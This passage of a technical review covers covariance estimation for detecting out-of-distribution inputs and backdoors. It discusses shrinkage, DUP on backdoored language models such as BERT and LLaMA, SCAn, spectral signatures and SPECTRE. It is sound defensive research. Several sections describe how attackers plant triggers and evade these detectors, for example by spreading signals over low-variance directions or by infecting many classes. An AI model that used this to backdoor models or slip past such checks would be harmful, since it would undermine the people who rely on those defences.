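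$$a^2=\|\Sigma-\bar\lambda I\|^2,\qquad b^2=\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\|^2 .$$

The first is the squared distance from the true covariance to the target, and the second is the expected squared error of the sample covariance. If the mean is known, the sample covariance is correct on average, and the expected squared error of the weighted average (with $\bar\lambda I$ as the target) is

$$\rho^2a^2+(1-\rho)^2b^2 .$$

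The first term is bias, which grows as the estimate moves towards the target, and the second is sampling error, which shrinks. The sum is smallest at

$$\rho^*=\frac{b^2}{a^2+b^2}.$$

At this weight, shrinkage reduces the expected squared error of the sample covariance by exactly the fraction $\rho^*$. When the sample covariance is poor, $\rho^*$ is large, so shrinkage removes much of the error.

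Nobody knows $a^2$ and $b^2$ in practice, since both depend on the true covariance, but the samples provide estimates. If $z_k$ are the features after subtracting their mean, the estimated weight is

$$\hat\rho=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\|z_kz_k^\top-\hat\Sigma\|^2}{\|\hat\Sigma-mI\|^2}\right).$$

The sample covariance is the average of the $n$ matrices $z_kz_k^\top$. The numerator estimates the error in this average from how much the matrices differ, and the denominator estimates $a^2+b^2$.

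Ledoit and Wolf proved that the estimated weight does as well as the best possible one as $d$ and $n$ grow together with $d/n$ bounded. The proof does not assume Gaussian data, but it needs limits on the higher moments, which heavy-tailed features may not satisfy. In their simulations, the theory was a good approximation from about 20 samples and 20 features.

For Gaussian features whose 512 variances decline as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the formula gives an optimal weight of about 0.51 with 30 samples, 0.09 with 300 and 0.01 with 3,000. If all the true variances are equal, the optimal weight is 1 for any number of samples, so the estimator discards the sample correlations.

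According to *Covariance estimation*, a page in the manual for the scikit-learn software library, a later variant called oracle approximating shrinkage has a smaller squared error if the data are Gaussian. According to the same page, shrunk estimators are as sensitive to outliers as the sample covariance. So although shrinkage corrects for having too few samples, it does not protect against poisoned ones.

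### Detection with a few examples per class

The most direct test of the whole argument comes from text classification. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (dated 2023 but not posted to arXiv until September 2026), Talur, Smirnov and Missault studied chatbots that sort requests by intent, such as setting an alarm, and should recognise requests that fit none of their intents. A company setting up a new chatbot may have only five or ten example sentences per intent.

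To test whether the covariance estimate caused the poor detection in this setting, researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768 features in its last layer, on five sentences for each of the 12 intents in the ROSTD dataset. They then varied only the number of sentences used to estimate the covariance. The AUC was 84.98% with 60 sentences and 98.92% with 30,000. A network fine-tuned on the full dataset reached 99.8%, so five sentences per intent were nearly enough to learn good features.

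The practical difference is larger than it looks from the AUCs. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the normal requests, the detector missed 75% of the foreign requests when the covariance was estimated from 60 sentences and 5% when it was estimated from 30,000.

Most of the improvement came with the first 400 sentences, even though the detector had to use the pseudo-inverse because there were fewer sentences than the 768 features. A usable distance evidently did not require variance estimates in all 768 directions, probably because the features of a network fine-tuned for 12 intents vary mainly in far fewer directions.

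Talur and colleagues then estimated the covariance from only the five or ten examples per class and compared four estimators. They set the shrinkage weight to 0.1 and repeated each experiment 20 times with new training examples. The table gives the average AUCs in percent, ordered by the number of samples. ROSTD coarse is a version of ROSTD with three broad intents, SNIPS has five intents, with two others held out as foreign requests, and CLINC150 has 150 intents.

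| Dataset | Examples per class | Samples in total | Sample covariance | Diagonal | Shrinkage | Ledoit–Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD coarse | 5 | 15 | 71.39 | 94.79 | 94.94 | 94.93 |
| SNIPS | 5 | 25 | 76.63 | 90.46 | 90.23 | 90.23 |
| ROSTD coarse | 10 | 30 | 87.23 | 95.99 | 96.48 | 96.45 |
| SNIPS | 10 | 50 | 85.27 | 90.57 | 90.68 | 90.67 |
| ROSTD | 5 | 60 | 85.13 | 93.87 | 94.39 | 94.33 |
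| ROSTD | 10 | 120 | 94.44 | 96.79 | 97.37 | 97.27 |
| CLINC150 | 5 | 750 | 94.34 | 94.42 | 94.84 | 94.76 |
| CLINC150 | 10 | 1,500 | 96.07 | 95.73 | 96.05 | 96.00 |

Shrinkage gained 24 points with 15 samples, 9 with 60, half a point with 750 and nothing with 1,500 (about two samples per feature). A further experiment on CLINC150 fits this pattern. With ten examples per class, shrinkage was far ahead when the classifier had few intents, and its lead narrowed as the number of intents grew.

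These results strongly support regularising the covariance but offer little support for the claim about correlations. The diagonal estimator, which discards all correlations, came within 0.6 points of shrinkage in every row and was slightly ahead on SNIPS with five examples. On the smaller datasets, these differences are minor compared with the variation of about three points between sets of five examples. The choice between a fixed weight and the Ledoit–Wolf weight made even less difference. At these sample sizes, nearly all of the gain came from accounting for the directions in which the few samples happened not to vary.

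On ROSTD with five examples per class, shrinkage closed about two thirds of the performance gap between the small-sample covariance and one estimated from 30,000 sentences, leaving 4.5 points. Better estimates of the correlations may explain the rest. But Talur and colleagues did not try the diagonal estimator with 30,000 sentences, so better estimates of the individual variances could also contribute.

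The regularised distance was also compared with detectors that use the classifier's output scores or gradients. These outperformed the sample covariance in almost every case at five examples per class. The best covariance-based detector beat the best of them on three of the four datasets, by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

The covariance came from the same sentences that Talur and colleagues used to fine-tune the network for 45 passes. This limits what the experiment implies for a backdoor defender, whose clean set is normally not used in training. The network probably clusters the sentences it was trained on more tightly than new ones, which would make the sample covariance less accurate than sampling error alone would.

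### Whether shrinkage blurs the directions that matter

The main objection to this approach is that the Ledoit–Wolf weight minimises squared error averaged over the whole covariance matrix. The large variances dominate that error, whereas the Mahalanobis distance depends most on the small ones.

An estimate can do very well by the Ledoit–Wolf criterion and still be useless for computing distances, as the example with 512 declining variances shows. With 300 samples and the optimal weight, the expected squared errors of all the matrix entries add up to about 0.145. Replacing the smaller half of the true variances with zero would produce a total squared error of only 0.002, but the matrix would have no inverse. Ledoit and Wolf note that when some true eigenvalues are close to zero and $d/n$ is not small, their estimator is better conditioned than the true covariance, meaning that its smallest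 and largest variances are closer together. A real anomaly in a direction with a tiny variance then gets too low a score.

Shrinkage blurs the small variances, but a few samples could not have located them anyway. A direction with a very small estimated variance usually does not have a very small true variance, because the estimated eigenvectors are wrong too. Ledoit and Wolf show that the true variances along the estimated eigenvectors are, on average, closer together than the true eigenvalues. An estimate should therefore pull the extreme sample eigenvalues inwards even further than their true values.

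Whether the loss matters in practice depends on where anomalies show up. Rippel and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis (PCA), which sorts the eigenvectors by variance. On the 272-feature layer, they compared detectors that kept only the high-variance directions with detectors that kept only the low-variance ones.

| Directions kept | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 96.7% |
| Those with the most variance, 99% of the total | 93.4% |
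| Those with the most variance, 95% of the total | 87.1% |
| Those with the least variance, 1% of the total | 96.1% |
| Those with the least variance, 0.01% of the total | 89.6% |

Using only the directions that hold the last 1% of the variance gave almost the full AUC. Using only those that hold the last 0.01%, on average about 16 directions, still gave a better result than using the directions that hold 95% of the variance. Rippel and colleagues suggest that defects change combinations of features that hardly vary among normal images.

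Shrinkage distorts the lowest variances most. Even so, when Rippel and colleagues estimated the covariance with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, the low-variance directions still separated defective images from normal ones, at least with a couple of hundred images for 272 features. They did not vary the shrinkage weight or compare it with one chosen for detection, so their results do not show how much of the signal was lost.

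Ranking inputs correctly was also much easier than setting a threshold. Rippel and colleagues used the chi-square distribution to set a threshold that should have flagged 0.3% of normal images, but with a smaller version of the network it flagged 99.8%. Adding rotated and otherwise altered copies of the training images reduced this to 13.5%. With the larger network that gave the best AUC, the figure was still 44.7%.

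### Dropping directions instead

A defender could also reduce the number of features until the covariance is easy to estimate, but choosing what to drop is difficult. Defard and colleagues compared two ways of cutting their 448 features to 100. Keeping the 100 highest-variance directions reduced the AUC from 97.1% to 93.5%, while keeping 100 random features reduced it only to 96.7%. With 200 dimensions, the AUCs were 95.7% and 97.0%, respectively.

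Random selection probably works because each feature mixes many eigenvectors, so a random subset retains some information about the low-variance ones. It also raises the number of samples per feature from about 0.5 to 2.4. That makes it a serious alternative to shrinkage for a defender with hundreds of samples, but a defender with 30 would have to drop nearly all the features to reach the same ratio. Defard and colleagues also used a ridge term alongside random selection.

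In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) make the opposite choice to Rippel and colleagues and discard the low-variance directions as noise. They apply general-purpose image models to new classification tasks without retraining them. They argue that a new task may leave many of a model's features unused, so some variances are close to zero and the Mahalanobis distance magnifies the noise in those directions. They keep the directions that hold 99% of the variance, or 95% if the variances decline slowly. Across three models, four tasks and two levels of difficulty, their distance beat both the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 averages.

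The disagreement may come from the kinds of anomalies tested. Bolluyt and Comaniciu's foreign images mostly show different subjects, such as house numbers instead of animals and vehicles, and could easily differ from normal images in the directions where normal images vary most. A scratch on a metal part changes an image much less. Bolluyt and Comaniciu's baselines also do not include a shrunk covariance, which would likewise stop near-zero variances from dominating the distance. Their results are evidence against trusting tiny variances, but not evidence that deleting those directions is better than correcting their variances.

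*SubspaceAD* (2026), another recent method for inspection with very few images, discards the high-variance directions instead. It applies PCA to the features of small image patches and scores each patch by the squared length of its component outside those directions. *One Subspace Is Not Enough* (2026) first groups similar patches and gives each group its own set of directions. The squared-length score is close to what shrinkage produces when samples are scarce, since both weight all the remaining directions equally. But shrinkage still gives some weight to the high-variance directions, so it can catch an anomaly that goes unusually far along one of them.

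Choosing directions by their usefulness for detection instead of their variance would be better still, if a defender could do it. *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection* (Gula and Bertoldo, 2023) tested this on MVTec AD. The method starts from a Ledoit–Wolf covariance and adds one eigenvector at a time, always taking the one that most improves the AUC. When selection and evaluation used the same test images, fewer than ten eigenvectors gave a near-perfect AUC in seven of the 15 categories.

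The selected directions showed no consistent relation to variance. Gula and Bertoldo take this to contradict both PCA and Rippel and colleagues' reversal of it. The findings can be reconciled if useful directions occur at all levels of variance. A few directions typically hold most of the variance, so the low-variance group would then contain most of the useful ones because it is larger.

When Gula and Bertoldo chose directions using one type of defect and tested them on the others, performance usually fell well short of what the first experiment showed was possible, and it varied with the defect used for selection. This is a strong practical argument for keeping every direction, because a backdoor defender normally has no triggered inputs to use for selection.

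### Backdoors in language models

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies a shrunk covariance directly to the defender's problem. The defender has downloaded a language model from an untrusted source and has a limited set of clean texts but none of the training data. The defender splits the clean set in two, fits the detector on one part, and uses the other to set a threshold that flags 5% of clean texts.

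The detector works in three steps:

1. It picks the three layers in which the classes of the clean texts are best separated, relative to the spread within each class.
2. In each of these layers it fits a Gaussian with one overall mean and a shrunk covariance, and it averages the new text's three Mahalanobis distances.
3. It adds a second score, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for the distance, that measures how far a single direction dominates the changes in the text's features from layer to layer.

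Hu and colleagues tested four models, from BERT to language models with three billion parameters, on three text classification datasets. They planted four kinds of trigger: a rare word, a fixed sentence, a biblical writing style and a particular sentence structure. The last two are dynamic triggers.

The detector's average AUC was 98.1%. It missed 6.3% of triggered texts and flagged 5.9% of clean ones. (An appendix to the paper swaps the definitions of these two error rates, but only the definitions used here fit a threshold set on clean texts.) The best competing detector, which counts neurons with unusual activations, had an average AUC of 94.6% and missed 32.5% of triggered texts.

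The detector did worse in some cases than its averages suggest. On the movie-review dataset, it missed 44% of the texts with the sentence-structure trigger when the model was BERT. With a three-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it missed 32% of the texts with the rare-word trigger, although the AUC was 94.4%.

Detection relied mostly on the Gaussian distance. When Hu and colleagues removed the second score, the AUC changed by about one point or less in 11 of 12 combinations of model and attack. In the other, the rare-word trigger in the BART model, it fell from 99.3% to 85.7%. The choice of layers mattered more than the second score. Using all layers instead of the best three lowered the AUC for the sentence-structure trigger in BERT from 90.3% to 76.5%.

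Hu and colleagues report that the detector's AUC remained competitive with as few as 200 clean texts, half for fitting and half for setting the threshold. BERT has 768 features per layer, so the 100 fitting texts provided about one sample for every eight features. They do not state the size of the clean set in their main experiments.

The defender can then use the flagged texts to retrain the model and remove the backdoor. On the movie reviews, this reduced the attacks' success rate from at least 82% to at most 6%. When the attacker had trained BERT to make the features of triggered texts resemble those of clean ones, the success rate after retraining was still at most about 12%.

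DUP is good evidence that a regularised Gaussian can find backdoors from about 100 clean samples. But Hu and colleagues did not run the same detector with a diagonal covariance, so it is unclear whether it works because of the correlations. On Talur and colleagues' data, the diagonal version would have done almost as well.

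## The case for one covariance shared by all classes

Regularisation makes up for missing samples by assuming something about the covariance matrix, such as equal variances in the directions the samples do not cover. A defender with a few clean images from each of many classes can instead assume that images vary around their class average in the same way in every class. The defender can then estimate a single covariance matrix from all the clean images and apply it to any class, including one that may be poisoned.

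Tang and colleagues built a backdoor detector on this idea, the Statistical Contamination Analyzer (SCAn), and published it together with a source-specific attack that makes attack images harder to tell apart from genuine members of the target class. SCAn uses the pooled covariance to test whether the images in each class of an untrusted training set form one group or two. In an infected class, one the attacker has targeted, the second group would be the attack images. The OOD detector of Lee and colleagues also pools deviations across classes, but it takes the class means from trusted data.

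### Identity and variation

After subtracting the overall mean, SCAn treats a feature vector from class $c$ as the sum of two independent parts:

$$z=\mu_c+\varepsilon,\qquad \mu_c\sim N(0,S_\mu),\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,S_\varepsilon).$$

The identity $\mu_c$ is the same for every image in the class, while the variation $\varepsilon$ differs from image to image. In face recognition, the identity is the person, and the variation includes smiles, poses and lighting.

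The key assumption is that $S_\varepsilon$ is the same for all classes. Tang and colleagues argue for it intuitively, since anyone can smile, and they believe it also holds for traffic signs and many other subjects. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, notes that a distribution of variation learned from one class therefore carries over to the others. In principle, a defender could then test a class for which they have no clean images. Sharing the covariance also makes evasion harder, because an attacker who poisons one class can do little to change the variation in the others.

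SCAn estimates both covariances from the clean set with an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

1. It estimates the identity of each class from the current covariances. For a class with $m$ clean images whose average is $\bar z_c$, the formula in Tang and colleagues' appendix simplifies to
$$\hat\mu_c=S_\mu\left(S_\mu+\tfrac{1}{m}S_\varepsilon\right)^{-1}\bar z_c .$$
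The variation of each image is the remainder, $z-\hat\mu_c$.
2. It sets $S_\mu$ to the covariance of the estimated identities and $S_\varepsilon$ to the covariance of the remainders.

With many images per class, the estimated identity is almost the class average. With only a few images, the formula pulls it towards the overall mean, because their average still contains some of their variation. For a single feature with a variance of 4 between classes and 1 within them, the class average gets a weight of 0.80 with one image and 0.98 with ten. A standard EM algorithm would also add the remaining uncertainty about the identities to both covariances in the second step. Tang and colleagues leave this out. They have no proof that their version converges, but they found it worked in their experiments.

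The algorithm does not solve the problem of having fewer samples than features. The appendix replaces the inversion of a very large matrix, with $d$ rows for every image in a class, with inversions of $d$-by-$d$ matrices. One of these is $S_\varepsilon$, which the second step computes from the remainders without a ridge term. With fewer clean images than features, $S_\varepsilon$ is singular, so a defender has to add a ridge term, shrink the matrix or use a pseudo-inverse.

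### Splitting a class and testing the split

SCAn next divides the images of each class in the untrusted training set into two groups. It starts with a random division, estimates the group means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and computes the direction

$$v=S_\varepsilon^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2).$$

This is the Fisher discriminant, the direction along which the two means are furthest apart relative to the variation within the groups. SCAn puts an image in group 1 if

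$$v^\top z>\tfrac12\left(\mu_1^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}\mu_1-\mu_2^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}\mu_2\right)$$

and in group 2 otherwise, then re-estimates the means and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each image thus goes to the mean that is closer in Mahalanobis distance. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, which would send each image to the mean further away.)

A likelihood-ratio statistic then measures how much better two groups fit than one. For class $c$ it is

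$$J_c=\sum_i\left[(z_i-\mu_c)^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(z_i-\mu_c)-(z_i-\mu_{g(i)})^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(z_i-\mu_{g(i)})\right],$$

where $g(i)$ is the group of image $i$. Ma and colleagues derived a simpler form. If the groups contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ images, then

$$J_c=\frac{n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2).$$

The statistic is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two group means, multiplied by a factor that grows with the group sizes.

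An uninfected class also has a positive $J_c$. With Gaussian features, a random division would give a $J_c$ that follows a chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, so its average would be 512 for 512 features. But SCAn searches for a good division, and any set of points has some division that scores much higher than a random one. For 900 images from a single Gaussian, the best division gives a $J_c$ of roughly 2,000.

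SCAn deals with this by comparing the classes with each other. It uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median and which a few extreme values hardly affect. The anomaly index of a class is

$$J_c^*=\frac{|J_c-\operatorname{median}(J)|}{1.4826\cdot\operatorname{MAD}(J)}.$$

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the values are Gaussian. Tang and colleagues report a class as infected if its index exceeds $e^2\approx7.39$. They first rescale $J_c$ using its degrees of freedom, but this has no effect if every class has the same number of degrees of freedom. Likewise, an error in $S_\varepsilon$ that multiplies every $J_c$ by the same factor does not change the index.

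### How many clean images SCAn needed

Tang and colleagues tested SCAn on several image datasets, including GTSRB (39,209 training images of 43 kinds of traffic signs), ILSVRC2012 (about 1.3 million photographs of objects and animals) and MegaFace (about 4 million photographs of faces). They used four trigger patterns. In each training set, 2% of the images were attack images and 1% were correctly labelled cover images. With a clean set of 10% of the data, SCAn identified the target class of every infected model and flagged no other class. The target's index was orders of magnitude higher than those of the uninfected classes.

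Tang and colleagues report that SCAn also worked with a smaller clean set, only 0.3% of the data, and they used 1,000 clean images in their comparisons with other defences. BackdoorBench, a software library for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, includes a version of SCAn (*detection_pretrain.scan*) in which the user chooses the number of clean samples.

Working with 0.3% of the data is harder on some datasets than on others. That share would be about 12,000 images on MegaFace and 3,800 on ILSVRC2012, but only 118 on GTSRB, where the network has 512 features.

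Attacks that target many classes take more clean images to detect. With a clean set of 1%, SCAn began to miss some infected classes when Tang and colleagues planted eight or more triggers, each with its own target class. Detecting an attack on 21 of the 43 GTSRB classes took a clean set of 18%. A likely reason is that each additional infected class raises the median absolute deviation, so the covariance must be estimated more accurately. Once more than half of the classes are infected, the median itself comes from an infected class and the comparison fails. However, such an attack is also less effective. On ILSVRC2012, its success rate fell from 99.3% to 58.4%, and the model's accuracy on clean images fell from 76.3% to 71.1%.

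Ma and colleagues independently tested SCAn on models with fixed triggers. On GTSRB, it found 95.9% of the infected classes, and 96.5% of the classes it flagged were infected. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 92.5% and 90.2%. Ma and colleagues allow the defender 30 clean images per class. If SCAn had only those, it found most of the infected CIFAR-10 classes with a covariance that covered at most 290 of 512 dimensions.

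### Why a rough covariance can be enough

The simpler form of $J_c$ helps explain this. SCAn compares two averages, each taken over many images, so it can clearly detect a displacement that noise would hide in a single image.

Suppose a class contains 900 clean images and 800 attack images, about as many as Tang and colleagues planted in GTSRB, and the centres of the two groups are seven standard deviations apart. With an accurate covariance, $J_c$ is about $424\times49\approx20{,}800$, ten times its value in an uninfected class.

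Now suppose the covariance comes from 118 clean images. If all 43 classes are represented, the deviations from the class averages span at most $118-43=75$ dimensions. With a pseudo-inverse, SCAn ignores all other directions, so a displacement in a random direction keeps only about 15% of its squared length. If the variances in the 75 dimensions were correct, $J_c$ would be about 3,000 in the infected class and 1,000 in an uninfected one. The estimated variances will be wrong, but all classes share the same errors, so much of the effect cancels when the classes are compared.

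A detector that scored one image at a time would have little chance with the same covariance. The displacement would add about 7 to an attack image's squared distance, while the squared distances of clean images have a standard deviation of about 12. It is therefore plausible that SCAn succeeds with 118 images, though they would be too few for an ordinary Mahalanobis detector.

SCAn's advantage depends on having many attack images. When there are few, the factor in $J_c$ is slightly less than their number. In the example with an accurate covariance, 50 attack images give a $J_c$ of about 2,300, barely above the value for an uninfected class. SCAn can also check inputs as they arrive, by adding each new image to those already in its class and repeating the division. Tang and colleagues report that this online detection becomes reliable after about 50 attack images, so an attacker who needs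 only a few successes may never be caught. Online detection is also slow. Ma and colleagues measured 13.6 seconds per image, against 0.04 seconds for a defence that blends the input with clean images and checks whether the prediction changes.

### What pooling gains

Pooling multiplies the effective sample size by almost the number of classes, with the shortfall arising because estimating each class average uses up one sample. The table shows this for GTSRB, assuming the clean images are spread evenly over the classes. The number of independent deviations is the number of samples minus one for each estimated average.

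| Clean images | Independent deviations in one class | Independent deviations after pooling | Pooled deviations per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 (0.3%) | 1.7 | 75 | 0.15 |
| 392 (1%) | 8 | 349 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 957 | 1.9 |
| 3,921 (10%) | 90 | 3,878 | 7.6 |

Pooling gives an invertible covariance from 1,000 clean images, whereas even a 10% clean set is far too small to give each class its own. Estimation error multiplies the separation of two groups along the Fisher discriminant by $\sqrt{1-d/n}$, the same factor as for single distances, where $n$ is the number of pooled deviations. If the features are Gaussian, about 68% of the separation remains with 1,000 clean images and about 93% with 3,921.

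A defender can't enlarge the sample further by borrowing a covariance from another network. Tang and colleagues trained 100 networks on GTSRB with the same architecture and settings, varying only the random initial weights, and compared $S_\varepsilon$ between all 4,950 pairs. The difference between two networks' matrices was typically about as large as the matrices themselves, which is unsurprising because nothing makes feature 17 of one network correspond to feature 17 of another. Tang and colleagues present this difference as protection against an attacker who trains a substitute network to work out the covariance.

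### When the classes differ

Pooling reduces sampling error but adds bias, because the pooled matrix estimates the average covariance across classes rather than that of the class under test. Along any direction chosen in advance, pooling 30 Gaussian samples from each of 43 classes reduces the standard error of a variance estimate from 26% to 4%. The pooled estimate is therefore better for a class unless its true variance in that direction differs from the average by more than about a quarter. The case for pooling is even stronger for the whole matrix, since 30 images from one class vary in at most 29 directions.

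But when one class differs substantially, more clean data will not remove the error. Suppose a clean class has twice the average variance in every direction. Its squared distances then average 1,024 instead of 512, so a threshold suited to the other classes would flag nearly all of its images. Its $J_c$ also doubles, from about 2,000 to 4,000. If the uninfected classes have a MAD of 100, its index is 13.5, and SCAn wrongly reports it as infected. The opposite error, a missed attack, is more likely in classes with unusually little variation. If a class has half the average variance, an attack needs about twice as many images to reach the same $J_c$, as long as those images remain a small share of the class.

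Differences in the shape of a class can have a similar effect. On MegaFace, Tang and colleagues found that classes of people photographed both as babies and as adults had a higher index than other uninfected classes. Each of these classes contains two groups, but neither group contains a trigger. In this case, the infected classes still had a much higher index.

SCAn also applies the pooled covariance to the attack images, which assumes that they vary in the same way as clean images. This assumption can't be checked on a clean set. Ma and colleagues argue that it fails when the trigger is dynamic, and in their tests with such triggers SCAn found fewer than half of the infected classes.

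## The case for robust estimation from the contaminated data itself

SCAn searches an untrusted training set for attack images, but it takes its covariance from a separate clean set. A defender who has the training data may not need that separate set. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 clean training images per class, while Ma and colleagues allow the defender only 30 trusted ones. After an attacker poisons a class, the clean images are still in the training data, but the defender doesn't know which ones they are.

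In most directions, the larger sample gives far more precise estimates. For Gaussian features, the standard error of a variance estimate falls from 26% to 2%. If an attacker adds 125 images to the class, with features centred seven clean standard deviations from the clean mean, the estimated variance in that direction rises from 1 to about 2.17, while the estimates in perpendicular directions hardly change. A robust estimator, which stays accurate when some samples are corrupt, has to correct this one large error.

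Someone who has only downloaded a finished model can't use this approach, because it needs the data that the model was trained on.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used the inflated variance itself to find the poison. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the samples with some label are poisoned, and the vector $\Delta$ is the difference between the mean features of the clean and poisoned samples. The covariance of the mixture is then

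$$\Sigma_{\text{mix}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}}+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top .$$

The last term adds variance only along $\Delta$. If it is large enough, the direction in which the mixture varies most lies close to $\Delta$, and the poisoned samples are at the extremes of that direction.

The defender first trains a network on the untrusted data. For each label, the defender then finds the direction of greatest variance and scores every sample by its squared distance from the mean along that direction. The defender removes the highest-scoring samples, 1.5 times as many as the upper bound they set on the number of poisoned samples, and trains a new network on the rest.

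Tran and colleagues proved that this works if the two means are far enough apart. Let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of the clean and the poisoned samples in every direction. If

$$\|\Delta\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

then some threshold on the score catches all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned samples and flags less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean ones. The proof does not assume Gaussian features. A version for finite samples replaces the 6 with 10, limits how far any sample can lie from its mean, and needs a number of samples of order $d\log n/\varepsilon$.

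The condition is hard to meet when there is little poison. Meeting it requires the means to be about $8\sigma$ apart with 500 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, and about $16\sigma$ apart with 125. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can succeed at smaller distances.

In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, Tran and colleagues tested the method by planting small marks, such as a single coloured pixel, in 250 or 500 images and labelling them as another class. One round of removal left no poisoned images in nine of 16 runs and at most 57 of 250 in the others. Even in the run with 57 left, the attack's success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining. The method also worked after they merged cats and dogs into a single, more varied class.

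The weakness is that $\sigma^2$ must bound the clean variance even in the direction where it is largest. Suppose the clean variance is 1 along $\Delta$ but 100 in some other direction. The 125 poisoned images from the earlier example raise the variance along $\Delta$ to only 2.17, so the other direction still has by far the most variance. The poisoned images look ordinary along that direction, so the method removes mostly clean ones.

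Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the poison's signal commonly lies in directions with less variance, much as Rippel and colleagues found for factory defects. An attacker can also put it there by using several triggers. In a three-pixel attack, each third of the poisoned training images carries a different coloured pixel, which spreads the signal over several directions. At test time the attacker applies all three pixels at once, which strengthens the trigger.

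### How SPECTRE works

Hayase and colleagues' method adds a robust covariance estimate to the same basic procedure:

1. It projects the features of all samples with a given label onto the $k$ directions in which they vary most.
2. It estimates the mean and covariance of the clean samples in these $k$ dimensions with a robust estimator.
3. It whitens all samples with these estimates, which means rescaling them so that the clean samples have a variance of about 1 in every direction. Extra variance in any direction is then a sign of poison.
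4. It gives every sample a quantum-entropy (QUE) score, which puts the most weight on the directions with extra variance.
5. It removes the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones, and the defender retrains the network.

The robust estimator in the second step is an existing algorithm. It uses the fact that the covariance of Gaussian data determines the variance of any quadratic function of the features. The algorithm looks for the quadratic function whose variance in the sample most exceeds the predicted value. If the excess is small, it returns the current covariance. Otherwise it discards the samples with the most extreme values of that function and repeats the process. Clean features with heavier tails than a Gaussian also produce an excess, so the algorithm can discard clean samples as if they were poisoned.

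The QUE score uses the covariance $\tilde\Sigma$ of all the whitened samples, clean and poisoned. For a whitened sample $h$ it is

$$\tau=\frac{h^\top Q\,h}{\operatorname{tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|-1}\right).$$

With $\alpha=0$, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by $k$. As $\alpha$ grows, the score approaches the squared distance along the direction with the most extra variance. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha=4$, which gives that direction $e^4\approx55$ times the weight of a direction with no extra variance.

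The weighting can make a large difference. In 50 whitened dimensions, the squared distance has a standard deviation of 10 among clean samples. A displacement of seven standard deviations adds 49 to the squared distance, or 4.9 of its standard deviations. If the poison has raised the variance in one direction to 2.17 and the others are still at 1, the same displacement along that direction moves the QUE score by about 34 of its standard deviations.

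In three test attacks, the QUE score left 0 of 500, 30 of 250 and 5 of 62 poisoned images in the data. The Mahalanobis distance with the same robust covariance left 3, 69 and 22. The QUE score therefore helps most when the poison is scarce or spread out, but a robust covariance alone can be enough against a large, simple attack.

### The choice of dimension

The features in these experiments have 4,096 dimensions, so the first step discards most of them by projecting the features onto $k$ directions. This could defeat the method's purpose, since the poison may lie in a low-variance direction that the projection removes. But if $k$ is too large, the projection keeps directions in which clean features are far from Gaussian, and the robust estimator fails.

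No single $k$ suited every attack. One attack with 500 poisoned images required $k$ of at most about 55, while another with 31 poisoned images required at least about 85. With $k$ fixed at 100, SPECTRE removed 87% of the poison on average but only 4% in the worst case. With $k=20$, it removed 77% on average and none in the worst case.

Hayase and colleagues therefore choose $k$ automatically. For each candidate value, they run the procedure, re-estimate the covariance from the remaining samples, whiten all samples with it and compute the average QUE score. A high average suggests that the procedure removed the right samples, because the poison then stands out from the rest. Choosing the $k$ with the highest average score removed 98% of the poison on average and 87% in the worst case. Comparing this score across labels also identified the attacked class in every experiment where the attack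 succeeded more than a third of the time.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows some results for attacks on the "deer" class, which has 5,000 clean images. The periodic attacks add a faint wave pattern to the image.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success, no defence | After spectral signatures | After SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
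| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 103 | 249 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 122 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 147 | 486 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| One wave | 250 | 2 | 249 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 0.1% |
| Two waves | 125 | 0 | 124 | 88.1% | 86.8% | 0.0% |

The retrained networks kept an accuracy of 92.5% to 93.5% on clean images, although SPECTRE always removes some clean images. With 125 poisoned images, it removes about 188, so at least 63 of the removed images are clean.

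SPECTRE also handled attacks in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. The attacker distorts images of the target class so that they are hard to recognise and adds a mark in the corners, which the network learns to rely on. SPECTRE removed every poisoned image in each such attack that succeeded more than 10% of the time. When only 15 images were poisoned, it removed none of them in any attack, but those attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time.

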